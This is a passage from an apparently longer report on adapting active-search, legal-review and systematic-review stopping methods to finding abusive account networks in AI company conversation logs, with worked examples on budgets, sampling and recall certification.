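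Turner and colleagues also varied the strength of homophily in artificial networks, where linked people were alike with a probability between 0.5 (pure chance) and 0.9. The simulated reviewer read 500 messages in each run. At 0.7 and above, the Bayes linear search found more relevant messages than the search that treated pairs separately. At 0.5, the two searches did about equally well.

That result is less reassuring for logs than it looks, because two pairs in an email network can share a person. A finding about one pair is then informative about the other, even without homophily. The next table repeats the three-person example, with D added, under three assumptions about linked people. Each cell shows the chance that a first message is relevant, before and after the reviewer finds a relevant A–B message.

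| Linked people tend to be | Weight if alike | Weight if different | First B–C message | First C–D message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alike | 1.5 | 1 | 0.38 to 0.53 | 0.38 to 0.41 |
| neither | 1 | 1 | 0.35 to 0.46 | 0.35 to 0.35 |
| different | 1 | 1.5 | 0.32 to 0.40 | 0.32 to 0.30 |

The B–C message becomes more likely to be relevant in every row, because B took part in the A–B message. The C–D message shares no participant with the A–B message, so it becomes more likely to be relevant only if linked people are alike (homophily). Conversations in two different accounts are like the A–B and C–D messages because they also have no participant in common. Without homophily, a finding in one account doesn't change the chance that the other is relevant, so the team gains nothing from following the link.

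Homophily can be missing even when the links are real, as it is among a reseller's unrelated customers, and operators can also break the pattern on purpose. The model doesn't adjust for this, because the searcher fixes the strength of the links in advance. If the first linked account is found to be harmless, the estimates for its neighbours fall, but the model will still spread the next finding just as widely.

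A company could instead measure how strong each kind of link is. After each confirmed case, it could take a random sample of the accounts connected to that case by each kind of link and count how many were relevant. If 20 of 50 accounts with a shared card were relevant but only one of 50 with a shared VPN exit was, the shared card should carry far more weight. The sample has to be random because choosing accounts that look suspicious would make every kind of link seem stronger than it is.

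## When should reviewers leave a productive cluster and look elsewhere?

If a team finds an account in which nearly every conversation is relevant, a greedy policy will keep selecting that account's conversations until they run out, even if a much larger network is active elsewhere in the log. Leaving early usually means finding less now for a chance of finding more later. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many reads the team has left and what it counts as a find.

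### Planning with a budget

Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying*, call this problem *active search*. A few items in a set are relevant, but the searcher doesn't know which and can read only a fixed number of them. A model, such as the network models described earlier, gives each unread item a probability *p* of being relevant and updates these probabilities after every reading. The searcher earns one point for each relevant item found and tries to earn as many as possible within the reading limit.

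The best policy comes from working backwards. Let *V*(*k*) be the expected number of finds from the last *k* reads, so *V*(0) is zero. The value of reading an item next is:

*p* × (1 + *V*(*k* − 1) after a relevant label) + (1 − *p*) × (*V*(*k* − 1) after an irrelevant label)

*V*(*k*) is the highest value of any unread item. With one read left, the formula reduces to *p*, so reviewers should always use the last read on the item with the highest *p*.

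Before the last read, a team can do better by choosing a conversation that is less likely to be relevant but would show whether related ones are worth reading. Suppose the team can read two of three conversations. A and B come from the same operator, and there is a 30% chance that both are relevant and a 70% chance that neither is. C is unrelated and has a 40% chance of being relevant. Under a greedy policy, the team reads C and then A or B, for an expected 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 finds. If it instead starts with A, then reads B if A is relevant and C if not, it can expect 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.88 finds.

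An exact calculation is infeasible for longer searches because the number of possible sequences grows as (2*n*)<sup>*k*</sup> for *n* items and *k* reads. With 10,000 flagged conversations and only five reads, there are about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> sequences. The usual shortcut is to plan as if only one, two or three reads remained.

### How much a short-sighted policy can lose

Garnett and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how badly this shortcut can perform. However many reads ahead a policy looks, there are searches in which a policy that looks one read further finds 1,000 times as much, or any other multiple.

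Suppose reviewers can read 1,000 conversations. The log contains 1,000 groups of 1,000 conversations, and all the conversations in a group have the same label. Each group has a 1% chance of being relevant. The log also contains 1,000 unconnected conversations, each with a 1.1% chance. A greedy policy reads only the unconnected conversations and finds 11 relevant ones on average. A policy that looks two reads ahead starts with the groups, because if the first conversation it reads in a group is relevant, the second will be too. It needs about 100 reads to find a relevant group and spends the rest of its budget there, so it finds about 901 relevant conversations on average.

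The general proof uses the same construction against a policy that plans *L* reads ahead, but replaces the unconnected conversations with small groups of *L*. Because the policy never plans to read more than *L* items from one group, it assigns no value to a larger group's extra items and chooses the small groups for their slightly better odds. Making relevant groups rarer and the budget larger increases the loss without limit.

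These are worst cases, built so that one label reveals a thousand others. If forty accounts share a payment card, labeling one tells reviewers more about the rest than it would if the accounts were unrelated, but real links are rarely as informative as the ones in these cases.

### Putting a value on the remaining reads

*Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues, 2018) shows that no fast algorithm can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best policy's finds. In the proof, a few "secret" items reveal the location of a large group of targets, and a search of reasonable length will almost certainly miss those items.

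They therefore offer an approximation, called efficient nonmyopic search (ENS), which takes the whole remaining budget into account. It assumes that after the next read, the searcher will choose all the remaining items at once. The best choice would then be the items with the highest probabilities, so the value of an item is:

its own *p* + the expected sum of the *k* − 1 highest probabilities after reading it

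In the example with three conversations, this gives 0.3 + (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4), or 0.88, for one of the pair and 0.7 for the third, which matches the exact calculation. An item scores well if it is likely to be relevant itself or if a relevant label would raise the chances of many others. The effect on other items matters less as the budget shrinks, so the policy gradually becomes greedy without anyone choosing when to switch.

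The gains in realistic tests were modest. In searches for compounds that bind to a biological target, each policy could test 500 of more than 100,000 candidates. The greedy policy found 289 binding compounds on average, a policy that looked two steps ahead found 297, and ENS found 303. With a different chemical description of the same compounds, the averages were 255, 261 and 276. ENS had a larger advantage in an artificial search where the relevant items lay in five separate areas. The two-step policy hardly ever left the central area, and ENS found about 40 more relevant items in 200 reads.

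A team using ENS has to know its budget, however. In a search for metallic glasses, ENS with a budget of 900 had made 89 finds after 100 tests, compared with 91 for the greedy policy, but finished with 815 to the greedy policy's 798. A team that plans for 900 reads and loses its reviewers after 100 would have done better with the greedy policy. Jiang and colleagues also warn that planning ahead may hurt if the model is wrong. If the model overrates a shared VPN exit as evidence that accounts are linked, the team would search for networks that don't exist.

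Reviewers working at the same time can't learn from items the others are still reading. On ten of the drug searches, choosing tests in batches of 100 instead of one at a time reduced the greedy policy's finds from 270 to 208, and those of a batch version of ENS from 295 to 264. A simple precaution is to assume that each assigned item will prove irrelevant and update the probabilities before assigning the next. This lowers the scores of similar items and spreads the reviewers out. With ENS and batches of 50, this assumption led to 269 finds, compared with 185 for the assumption that every assigned item would prove relevant.

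A safety team also has quick checks by a language model and slower ones by people. *Nonmyopic Multifidelity Active Search* (2021) adapts efficient nonmyopic search (ENS) to this mix by estimating the value of future checks from the number of slower checks remaining.

### Searching along the links

Active search can also work directly on a network. *Scaling Active Search using Linear Similarity Functions* (Venkatesan, Miller and colleagues, 2017) builds on a method by Wang and others that scores each unread item with a random walk. The walk moves along the links between items, following stronger links more often, and the score is the chance that it reaches an item labelled relevant before one labelled irrelevant. Suppose four accounts form a line, with links of equal strength. The first is labelled relevant, the last is labelled irrelevant, and the middle two are unread. The unread account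 next to the relevant one scores 2/3, and the other scores 1/3.

Clearing an account as harmless can block the walk. Suppose forty accounts link only to one central account. If a reviewer clears that account, every walk from the forty ends there, so all forty score zero whatever the team finds elsewhere. The method avoids this by placing each label on an extra point attached to the account, so that a walk can pass through the account without reaching the label.

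To account for later reads, the program adds an *impact factor* to each item's score. This factor is the item's score multiplied by the total rise in the other unread items' scores that would follow if the item proved relevant. An account with many unread neighbours can therefore rank above a slightly more suspicious account with none.

The original method becomes impractical above about 20,000 items. Venkatesan and colleagues handle millions by representing each item as a list of features and comparing two lists by their dot product, which is cosine similarity without dividing by the lists' lengths. The weighted lists of cards, exits and templates described earlier fit this form once each has been scaled to the same length. But a list with a separate entry for every payment card would have too many entries, so a company would have to compress it first.

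### Five policies in a conversation network

Nevo compared five policies in simulations of the network of 34 people, 17 linked to the embassy bombing and 17 bystanders. Each pair in contact had about 100 conversations, and the simulated analyst could read 300 in all. Nevo ran each policy 150 times.

| Policy | How it chooses the next conversation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | from the pair with the highest expected rate of relevant conversations | fewest finds, largest spread between runs |
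| Softmax | at random, strongly favouring pairs with high expected rates | among the best three, smallest spread |
| Value-difference exploration | explores while its estimates are changing fast, then becomes greedy | not clearly better than greedy |
| Wide exploration first | 20 reads across many pairs, at most three from each, then mostly the best pairs | among the best three |
| Knowledge gradient first | 40 reads chosen for their effect on later choices, then mostly the best pairs | among the best three |

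Nevo was surprised that the greedy policy was less than 10% behind, and suggests that the links explain it. Reading from the best pair also provides information about neighbouring pairs, so a greedy analyst explores a little without intending to.

A safety team runs each search only once, so the spread of results across runs matters more to it than the average. The greedy policy settled on a pair after a few reads and usually stayed with it until the pair's conversations ran out. That pair was one of the best in the network in some runs and mediocre in others.

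With 30 conversations per pair, the five policies did about equally well, because a greedy analyst who chose badly soon had to move on. With 350 per pair, which was more than the whole budget, the analyst could stay with a mediocre pair to the end, and the two policies that explored first found significantly more than the other three. Accounts also vary in size. A greedy reader would soon exhaust an account in Moonshot's relay network, but on Alibaba's busiest day an average account produced more than the team in the earlier example can read in a day.

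The network's shape also mattered. Nevo replaced the bombers' network with four tight groups and then with a single line, and the greedy policy was clearly the worst in both. More exploration helped in the line, where the best number of opening reads rose from 20 to 30 for wide exploration and from 40 to 50 for the knowledge gradient, probably because each person in a line has few neighbours to learn about.

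The comparison may be slightly unfair to the greedy policy. Nevo chose the other policies' settings by trying several values on the same networks, and the greedy policy has no settings to tune. A safety team couldn't tune a policy on the network it was trying to find.

### What counts as a find

Under all these policies, each relevant conversation is worth one point, so an account's fortieth relevant conversation counts as much as its first, even if the team already has enough evidence to ban the account.

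Nevo proposes multiplying a conversation's value by a discount once for each conversation already read from the same pair. With a discount of 0.9, the fortieth conversation is worth less than 2% of the first. Nguyen and Garnett (2022), in *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery*, divide relevant items into classes and give each further find in a class a smaller reward. For example, if the total reward for *m* finds in a class is ln(1 + *m*), the first find adds 0.69 and the fortieth adds 0.025. They adapt ENS to such rewards.

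Their policy trades quantity for variety. In one test, the searcher had 500 reads to find nine kinds of active compound among 100,000 inactive ones. ENS, which counts every find equally, found 415. The new policy, using a square-root reward, found 304. But on the logarithmic measure, its finds scored the same as a set with about nine of each kind, while the ENS finds scored the same as a set with fewer than four of each. The new policy did well on a measure it wasn't using, so a team may not need exactly the right reward curve, as long as each additional find of the same kind counts for less.

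A safety team could treat each account as a class, or each operator. If the reward counted only operators, then after the team found one of an operator's forty accounts, the other thirty-nine would add nothing, even though the team still wants to ban them. A workable reward might give a point for each new account, a bonus for each new operator and a small, shrinking amount for further evidence. The method also requires the number of classes in advance, but a team doesn't know how many operators there are. It could use its current clusters as provisional classes, but if it mistakes two operators for one, the method will treat the second operator's accounts as repeats and rank them lower.

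Legal reviewers have a related worry that CAL will reach high recall overall but miss whole categories of relevant documents. Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Multi-Faceted Recall of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, simulated reviews of topics with several facets and found that CAL efficiently reached high recall on each facet, as it later did on the subtopics of the Bush emails. But a legal review aims to find nearly everything, while a safety team that reads 500 of 10,090 flagged conversations may stop long before CAL has to move on to the less obvious facets.

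### Ten reads or a thousand

Suppose a team has three places to read next:

- an account it has already proved abusive, where 90% of the unread conversations are relevant
- ten linked accounts, each with a 30% chance of being abusive
- an unexplored part of the log, where each read has a 2% chance of exposing a network of 200 abusive accounts

We assume that the proven account has plenty of unread conversations, that reading one conversation is enough to tell whether any other account is abusive, and that the team counts an account as found only after reading one of its conversations. The unexplored part contains one such network. The table shows the expected results of spending the whole budget in one place.

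| Where the team reads | Relevant conversations, 10 reads | New accounts, 10 reads | Relevant conversations, 1,000 reads | New accounts, 1,000 reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proven account | 9 | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| Ten linked accounts | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Unexplored part | 1 | 1 | 200 | 200 |

A team that counts conversations would stay with the proven account under either budget and never find a new account. A team that counts accounts should read the linked accounts if it has ten reads. The unexplored part has an 18% chance of revealing the network within ten reads, but few reads would then remain to confirm the network's accounts.

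With 1,000 reads, the team can expect to find the network after about 50 and confirm all 200 of its accounts after about 250. That leaves enough reads for the ten linked accounts too, and the team should probably start with them, since they take only ten reads and may be doing harm now. If it had only 50 reads, for example, it would find more abusive accounts by exploring first and saving the last ten reads for the linked accounts in case it found nothing. If it did find the network, it could skip the linked accounts, because it would find an abusive account with every further read in the network.

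The requirement to read every account makes a large difference. If the team banned all 200 as soon as it found one, ten reads in the unexplored part would yield 37 accounts on average, and exploring would be the better choice under both budgets. But the team would be banning the other 199 based only on their links.

The answer also depends on the 2%, which is a guess. In the earlier example, 0.001% of all conversations were relevant. If each read had only that chance of exposing the network, 1,000 reads would yield 1.8 accounts on average, and 99% of the time they would yield none. Reviewers should therefore start exploring where there is some reason for suspicion, such as a group of flagged conversations that nobody has sampled, and read at random only as a defence against operators who learn what the team looks for.

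A cheap classifier can help to find the first lead in such a place. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, consider a searcher who can score candidates cheaply, check them at greater expense and stop at the first success. If the searcher knows how likely each score is to be right, the best policy is to check every candidate whose chance exceeds a break-even value *t*, where:

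cost of a check × average of max(*p* − *t*, 0) over all candidates = *t* × cost of a score

The expected cost of the first find is the cost of a check divided by *t*. In the earlier example, a classifier flagged about one conversation in 1,000, and 0.9% of the flags were relevant. If a score costs a twentieth of a cent, roughly what Clio cost per conversation, and a check costs $10, then *t* is 0.85%. The team should check the flagged conversations and ignore the rest, at an expected cost of about $1,180 for the first find.

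A team searching outside known clusters doesn't know how reliable the scores are there. Dughmi and colleagues offer a policy for this case that scores ever larger batches and checks the highest-scoring items in each. The policy assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of success, and they prove that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. On programming problems, where an AI model proposed answers and a program tested them, the policy always succeeded and used less than a fifth of the resources needed by the most efficient fixed plan that also always succeeded. In AI logs, the assumption could fail where it matters most, because a classifier trained on known misuse may give an unfamiliar campaign lower scores than harmless conversations.

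### Keeping the search affordable

Planning ahead takes much more computation than greedy ranking. According to *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning* (2024), a simple implementation of ENS takes a number of steps proportional to *n*<sup>2</sup> log *n*. For 10 million conversations, that is about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> steps before each read.

*Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* (Coleman, Chou and colleagues, 2020) reduces the work by considering only items that resemble those already labelled. Its method, SEALS, turns every item into an embedding and builds an index for quickly finding an item's nearest neighbours. Each time an item is labelled, SEALS adds its neighbours to the candidate pool. With 100 neighbours per item and 1,000 labelled conversations, the program would rank at most 100,000 candidates, or 1% of a log of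 10 million. ENS would need about 14,000 times fewer steps on a pool of that size than on the full log, although neither paper tests the combination.

The restriction barely reduced the share of relevant images found. In a collection of 640,000 images, a greedy search found 74.5% of the relevant ones when it ranked everything and 74.2% when SEALS limited it to about 6% of the collection. With 10 billion images, SEALS considered about 0.1% of them, and one 24-core machine chose each batch in seconds. Ranking the whole collection took several minutes on a cluster with tens of thousands of cores.

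At that scale, Coleman and colleagues also found that labelling the images most likely to be positive examples was a poor way to train a classifier, probably because many were near-duplicates. A log full of requests made from one template would have the same problem.

SEALS worked best for concepts whose images lay close together, such as monster trucks, and less well for scattered ones, such as meals. It starts from known examples (five in these tests) and spreads outwards to similar items, so it can miss an item that no chain of similar items connects to those examples. It might miss the request for a logo in the Russian campaign for this reason. A company could add candidates that share a payment card or device with the accounts already found, and a few conversations from each unsampled Clio group. Without such additions, the unexplored part of the log in the example above would never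 enter the pool, however large the budget.

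## When can the review stop, and how much has it missed?

A team can always stop when it runs out of time, but it then needs to know how much it has missed. Lawyers and medical researchers have the same problem. A party to a lawsuit may have to hand over 80% of its relevant documents, and missing studies can bias a medical review. Both groups decide when to stop by checking whether they are finding fewer relevant items, sampling what remains unread, testing whether recall (the share of relevant items found) has reached a target, or weighing the effort of reading more against the value of what they might find.

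### Stopping when the finds dry up

The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of irrelevant items in a row, such as 50, 100 or 200. The knee method stops the review once the total number of relevant items found is growing much more slowly than before. These rules need no extra reading, but they don't guarantee any level of recall, because many relevant items may remain after the ranking program stops finding them.

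*Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) points out that a low share of relevant items among the unread ones can still be a large number. If the share is 2%, a team that stops with 1,000 items unread misses 20 relevant ones, and a team that stops with 100,000 unread misses 2,000. In AI logs the share is tiny from the start. If one conversation in 100,000 is relevant, a random sample of 200 will contain no relevant conversations 99.8% of the time, even when the team has yet to find any.

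*Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening* (Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 stopping methods in simulated reviews of 81 collections. Relevant documents often stopped turning up for a while and then reappeared, and most methods ended the review during such a pause. In a search of AI logs, a pause might only mean that the team has read all of one operator's conversations and the program hasn't yet found the next operator's.

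Other methods use the ranking program's scores to estimate how many relevant items remain. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes one called QuantCI, which also allows for uncertainty in the estimate. Repke and colleagues found it safe most of the time, but it stopped too early in some reviews and never stopped in about half of all reviews. It would also miss a campaign that the program wrongly scored as harmless.

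Bin-Hezam and Stevenson (2025), in *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method*, train a neural network to decide when to stop. Their program, GRLStop, divides a ranked collection into 100 batches. After each batch, the network receives the share of relevant documents in every batch read so far, a classifier's estimates for the unread batches, and the target recall. During training, when the right stopping point is known, the network's total reward rises as it approaches that point and falls if it goes past it.

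With a target of 90% recall, GRLStop reached the target on 94% of the Bush email topics after reading 1% of the emails. On the Reuters news stories, it read 1.8% and reached the target on only 64% of topics, although average recall was 92%. A safety team would struggle to train it, because training requires similar collections whose relevant items are already known. It also reads in large batches. In a log of 10 million conversations, the first batch would contain 100,000, which would take a team that reads 500 a day 200 days to review.

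### Sampling the unread remainder

A team can't tell how many relevant items a program left out by labeling only the items it selected. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) by observing that those labels would be the same whether none of the other items were relevant or all of them were. The team therefore has to sample the unread items.

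If a share *p* of the unread items is relevant, a team that reads *n* of them at random has a (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> chance of finding no relevant items. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a team that finds none can be 95% confident that the share is no higher than about 3/*n* (the *rule of three*).

Suppose a team has found 900 relevant conversations and has a million left to read. It reads 3,000 of the unread ones at random and finds nothing relevant. Up to 3/3,000 of the unread conversations, or 1,000, may be relevant, so recall may be as low as 900/1,900, or 47%. If the sample had contained one relevant conversation, up to about 1,600 might remain, and recall could be as low as 36%.

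The table shows how many random reads this team would need to demonstrate higher recall, provided that all of them were irrelevant.

| Recall to demonstrate | Most that may remain | Random reads needed |
|---|---|---|
| 47% | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 80% | 225 | 13,000 |
| 90% | 100 | 29,000 |
| 95% | 47 | 60,000 |

These figures assume that the reader labels every conversation correctly. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari derive a correction for missed conversations: if the reader is sure to recognise only 80% of relevant ones, the upper limit is divided by 0.8. Up to 1,250 might remain, and recall could be as low as 42%. A reader might recognise almost none of the dating-app conversations described earlier, so a sample of single conversations would reveal very little about misuse of that kind.

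When nobody has read all the selected items, as in S-CAL, the number found is also uncertain, so the team needs two samples. In Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's example, a program selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. A reader finds 100 relevant sentences in a sample of 500 from the selected ones and none in a sample of 300 from the rest. With 95% confidence, the program has selected at least 4,983 relevant sentences and missed at most 853, so its recall is at least 85%.

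Some reviewers instead take their sample at the start, use it to estimate the total number of relevant items, and stop when they have found most of that number. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen calculate how often this fails in a collection of 20,000 documents, 500 of them relevant. With a first sample of 1,000 documents and a target of 95% recall, the reviewers would stop too early 48% of the time. Another 29% of the time, they would overestimate the total so badly that they read the whole collection.

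### Testing a recall target

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen turn sampling into a formal test. The team stops its ranked reading and samples the unread items at random. It calculates the smallest number of relevant items that could have been left when sampling began if recall was below the target. With 900 finds and a target of 80%, that number is 226. The team then calculates the probability of finding as few relevant items as it did if 226 were left. After 3,000 reads with no finds, the probability is 51%, so the team has to continue. It can stop once the probability is below 5%, which takes about 13,000 reads if it still finds nothing.

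In Repke and colleagues' comparison of 15 methods, only this test reliably met its target, although it stopped later than necessary. Müller-Hansen co-wrote both papers. The comparison applied the test to documents in ranked order, treating the latest ones as if they were a random sample. That is cautious only if the share of relevant documents is no higher among the unread ones than among those just read, and a campaign that the program ranks near the bottom would break this assumption. The researchers also excluded collections in which very few documents were relevant, generally less than 1%, which would rule out almost any AI log.

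In *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021), Lewis, Yang and Frieder sample before the ranked review begins. Reviewers read random items until they have found a preset number of relevant ones. Other reviewers then do the ranked review, stopping when they have found enough of the sampled items. To certify 80% recall with 95% confidence, the sample needs at least 14 relevant items, and with only 14 the review has to find them all. If recall were below 80%, the chance of finding all 14 would be less than 0.8<sup>14</sup>, or 4.4%. The guarantee holds for any ranking method, as long as the sample is random and its labels are correct.

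The table shows what it would take to certify 80% recall of the 90 relevant conversations among the 10,090 flagged in the earlier example.

| Relevant conversations in the sample | Number the review must find | Average random reads to collect the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 1,600 |
| 22 | 21 | 2,400 |
| 30 | 28 | 3,300 |
| 50 | 45 | 5,500 |

Collecting even 14 relevant conversations from the whole log would take about 1.4 million reads. The certificate for the flagged conversations takes fewer reads, but it doesn't cover the ten relevant conversations the classifier missed.

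A larger sample lets the review stop closer to 80%, and Lewis and colleagues found that this usually reduced the total amount of reading. In one category of news stories, the longest of 100 runs took 14 times as much reading with 14 sampled documents as with 30. The smallest sample took the least reading in a category where only 0.24% of documents were relevant, because finding each relevant document meant reading about 410 irrelevant ones. A safety team would probably be in the same position, but with a sample of 14, one harmless conversation wrongly labelled as relevant could keep the review going almost to the end of the log.

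### Testing until the target appears to be met

Many reviewers estimate recall after every batch and stop the first time the estimate reaches the target. This makes them stop too early on average, because an estimate that is too high by chance can end the review before recall reaches the target. In Lewis and colleagues' simplest example, every document in a large collection is relevant and the target is 50% recall. If the reviewers stop as soon as they have found five of ten sampled documents, their average recall is about 45%.

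A similar mistake is to sample the unread conversations each time reviewers stop finding relevant ones, and to end the review the first time a sample contains none. Suppose 1,000 relevant conversations remain among a million unread, and each sample contains 3,000. A single sample has only a 5% chance of containing no relevant conversations. If the team draws ten samples while the number remaining hardly changes, the chance that at least one contains none is about 40%.

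The team can avoid this by deciding in advance how many tests it will run and applying the Bonferroni correction described earlier. With ten tests, each is allowed a 0.5% chance of error, but each needs a sample about 1.8 times as large as a single test would need. Each test also needs new labels because, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari explain, labels used to improve a search can't also be used to certify it. Lewis and colleagues' rule needs no such adjustment, because it sets, before the review begins, how many of the sampled items the review must find.

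### Stopping when the decision is clear

Some reviews can answer their question long before they reach high recall. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, studied 135 questions about whether a medical test was accurate enough. Their better method stopped when the estimated accuracy was at least one margin of error away from the required level. For false alarms, it reached the same conclusion as the full evidence 97% of the time after finding 31% of the relevant studies. For the share of ill people detected, it did so 93% of the time after finding 42%. The method, which the researchers describe as a heuristic, recalculates its 95% interval after every study, so it is also open to the error of repeated testing.

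In *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026), the same researchers also count the cost of reading. The reviewer reads the next item only if:

chance that it provides useful evidence × value of knowing the truth > cost of reading it

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 30% chance that an account belongs to a fraud scheme. Leaving the account alone would cost $2,000 if it does, and acting against it would cost $1,000 if it doesn't. Leaving it alone is the better choice for now, because the expected loss is $600 (0.3 × $2,000), compared with $700 for acting. Knowing the truth would avoid that $600 loss, so if the next conversation has a 5% chance of settling the question, reading it is worth up to $30. The reviewer should read it if doing so costs $10. After several harmless conversations, the chance of fraud might fall to 5% and the chance that the next conversation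 settles the question to 1%. Reading it is then worth at most $1, so the reviewer should stop.

The researchers tested this rule on 1,000 patent applications, half of which should have failed because earlier patents already covered the invention. In one setting, the rule stopped the search after 3.4 documents on average and led to the right decision 89% of the time. Lewis and colleagues' rule stopped it after 2,148 and always led to the right decision. The test counted each document read as a loss equal to a thousandth of all the gains and losses at stake, so the longer search lost more than the decision was worth. Reading 100 documents gave the right decision 96% of the time, which might be the better choice where mistakes are more serious.

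The rule needs accurate probabilities, and in these tests the ranking didn't change as the reviewer read. The simple form of the rule also doesn't account for what a finding would reveal about linked accounts. If an account in the example has a one in 1,000 chance of being fraudulent, finding out whether it is fraudulent is worth only $2, so the reviewer would never open it. A team that used only this rule would have no estimate of the misuse in the accounts it left unread.

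### When relevant conversations are very rare

By the rule of three, a team that wants to rule out a prevalence of 1 in 100,000 has to read about 300,000 random conversations without finding a relevant one. At 500 a day, this would take 600 days. Even then, a log that grows by 10 million conversations a day could still be gaining up to 100 relevant ones a day.

A team has to read a lot to show that little is missing, however it chooses what to read. Suppose 10 million conversations are unread and the team wants to show that fewer than 100 of them are relevant. Simple random sampling takes about 295,000 reads. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a lower limit for every method, including those that choose each item after seeing the last label. Suppose a method passes a search that left 100 or more relevant conversations unread at most 5% of the time, and passes one that left none at least 95%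 of the time. It then needs at least 90,000 reads on average when nothing is missing. CAL saves reading by assuming that relevant items resemble one another, but this guarantee has to hold even if they don't.

A language model could do most of the reading. At Clio's 2024 cost per conversation, reading 300,000 conversations would cost less than $150, although a more careful check would cost more. If the model wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, people would have about 300 to check, which is less than a day's work.

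The share of relevant conversations that the model would detect is harder to measure. If it detected half, the sample would have to be twice as large. A test on the company's past cases would probably overestimate this share because of the selection bias described earlier.

### Sampling accounts

A reader may need several conversations from an account to understand any of them, so a team might pick accounts at random and read 20 conversations in each. Conversations in the same account tend to be alike, so the twentieth adds less information than one from a new account would. The standard correction divides the sample size by:

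1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

Here *m* is the number of conversations read per account. The correlation *r* is 0 if conversations in an account are no more alike than others, and 1 if they always have the same label. With 20 conversations per account and a correlation of 0.5, the sample is only as informative as an independent sample 10.5 times smaller. The correlation should be about 0.5 if, as assumed earlier, half of the conversations in each relevant account are relevant.

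In the example with 900 finds, 3,000 conversations from 150 accounts would provide only as much information as about 286 independent ones. If all 3,000 were irrelevant, up to about 10,500 relevant conversations might remain instead of up to 1,000, and recall could be as low as 8%.

A team can avoid this loss by drawing each conversation separately from the whole log. The rule of three then holds no matter how clustered the relevant conversations are. But busy accounts dominate such a sample. Alibaba's accounts averaged 860 requests each on its busiest day, while accounts in the July campaign against OpenAI averaged two. In a sample from Alibaba's busiest day, a conversation would be 430 times as likely to come from an account with 860 requests as from an account with two.

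To estimate how many relevant accounts it has missed, the team should pick unread accounts at random, with equal chances, and count each account once. Suppose the million unread conversations belong to 50,000 accounts with 20 each. If the team reads all the conversations in 150 randomly chosen accounts and finds nothing relevant, up to 2% of accounts, or 1,000, may still be relevant.

The team could instead read one random conversation in each of 3,000 accounts. If half of a relevant account's conversations are relevant, each read has a 50% chance of exposing such an account. If the team found nothing, the upper limit on the share of relevant accounts would be 0.1% divided by 0.5, or 0.2%, which is 100 accounts. This is a much tighter limit for the same amount of reading. The method works only when a single conversation can reveal the misuse. Otherwise the team has to read whole accounts,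 and perhaps the accounts linked to them.

When reviewers sample by account, an operator with 1,000 accounts is far more likely to appear in the sample than one with three. Many small operations could therefore remain undetected even if the estimate of missed accounts is low.

### Logs that never end

Lewis and colleagues don't cover collections that grow during a review, leaving them for future work. An AI company's log grows every day, so a review of the whole log is never finished. The company can limit each review to a fixed period, such as a month, and sample the conversations from that period that the team hasn't read. It could then report that it found 900 relevant conversations from October and, with 95% confidence, missed no more than 1,000. If the company deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days, it has to take the sample before deleting them.

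One way is to sample the same fraction of unread conversations each week and combine the results. Suppose 250,000 conversations a week remain unread and the team reads 750 of them at random. After four weeks with no finds, the team can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the month's conversations are relevant, or up to about 1,000, even if the share varied from week to week. The limit for any single week is 0.4%, which is also about 1,000 conversations, so all the missed ones could have come from one week. For all four weekly limits to hold together with 95% confidence, each rises to 0.58%.

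Every new period adds another chance of error. If each monthly limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong limit in a year is 46%. A limit for October also can't be applied to November, because operators may have changed their behaviour by then.

The company should publish its assumptions with the estimate, which reviewers in other fields often fail to do. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* found that 57 of 96 research reviews that automatically excluded records did not state their stopping criteria. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* calls for rules that let reviewers say how confident they are that they have reached a given recall. For AI logs, the company should also state the period covered, whether the estimate counts conversations or accounts, and the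 assumed chance that a reader recognises misuse.

Closing a period also splits campaigns that run across its end. A conversation that looked harmless in October may prove relevant in November, when the team links its account to a network. The company would then have to relabel October's sample and revise the estimate, which it can do only if it kept the sampled conversations and enough account data to recognise the link.

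## What happens when operators manipulate the clusters and react to bans?

The operator of a network of AI accounts decides which payment cards, internet addresses and prompts the accounts share. The operator also sees which accounts the company bans, and can change the others the same day. Lawyers searching through emails don't have this problem because their collection is fixed. The people who wrote the emails may have chosen guarded words, like those who called an accident an "unfortunate situation", but they weren't trying to mislead a ranking program, and they can't rewrite an email after learning which ones the reviewers opened.

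The methods of legal review work fairly well on a closed period, such as last October, because past conversations, like old emails, don't change. They are less suited to future conversations, since what the team learns about October's networks may no longer be true in November.

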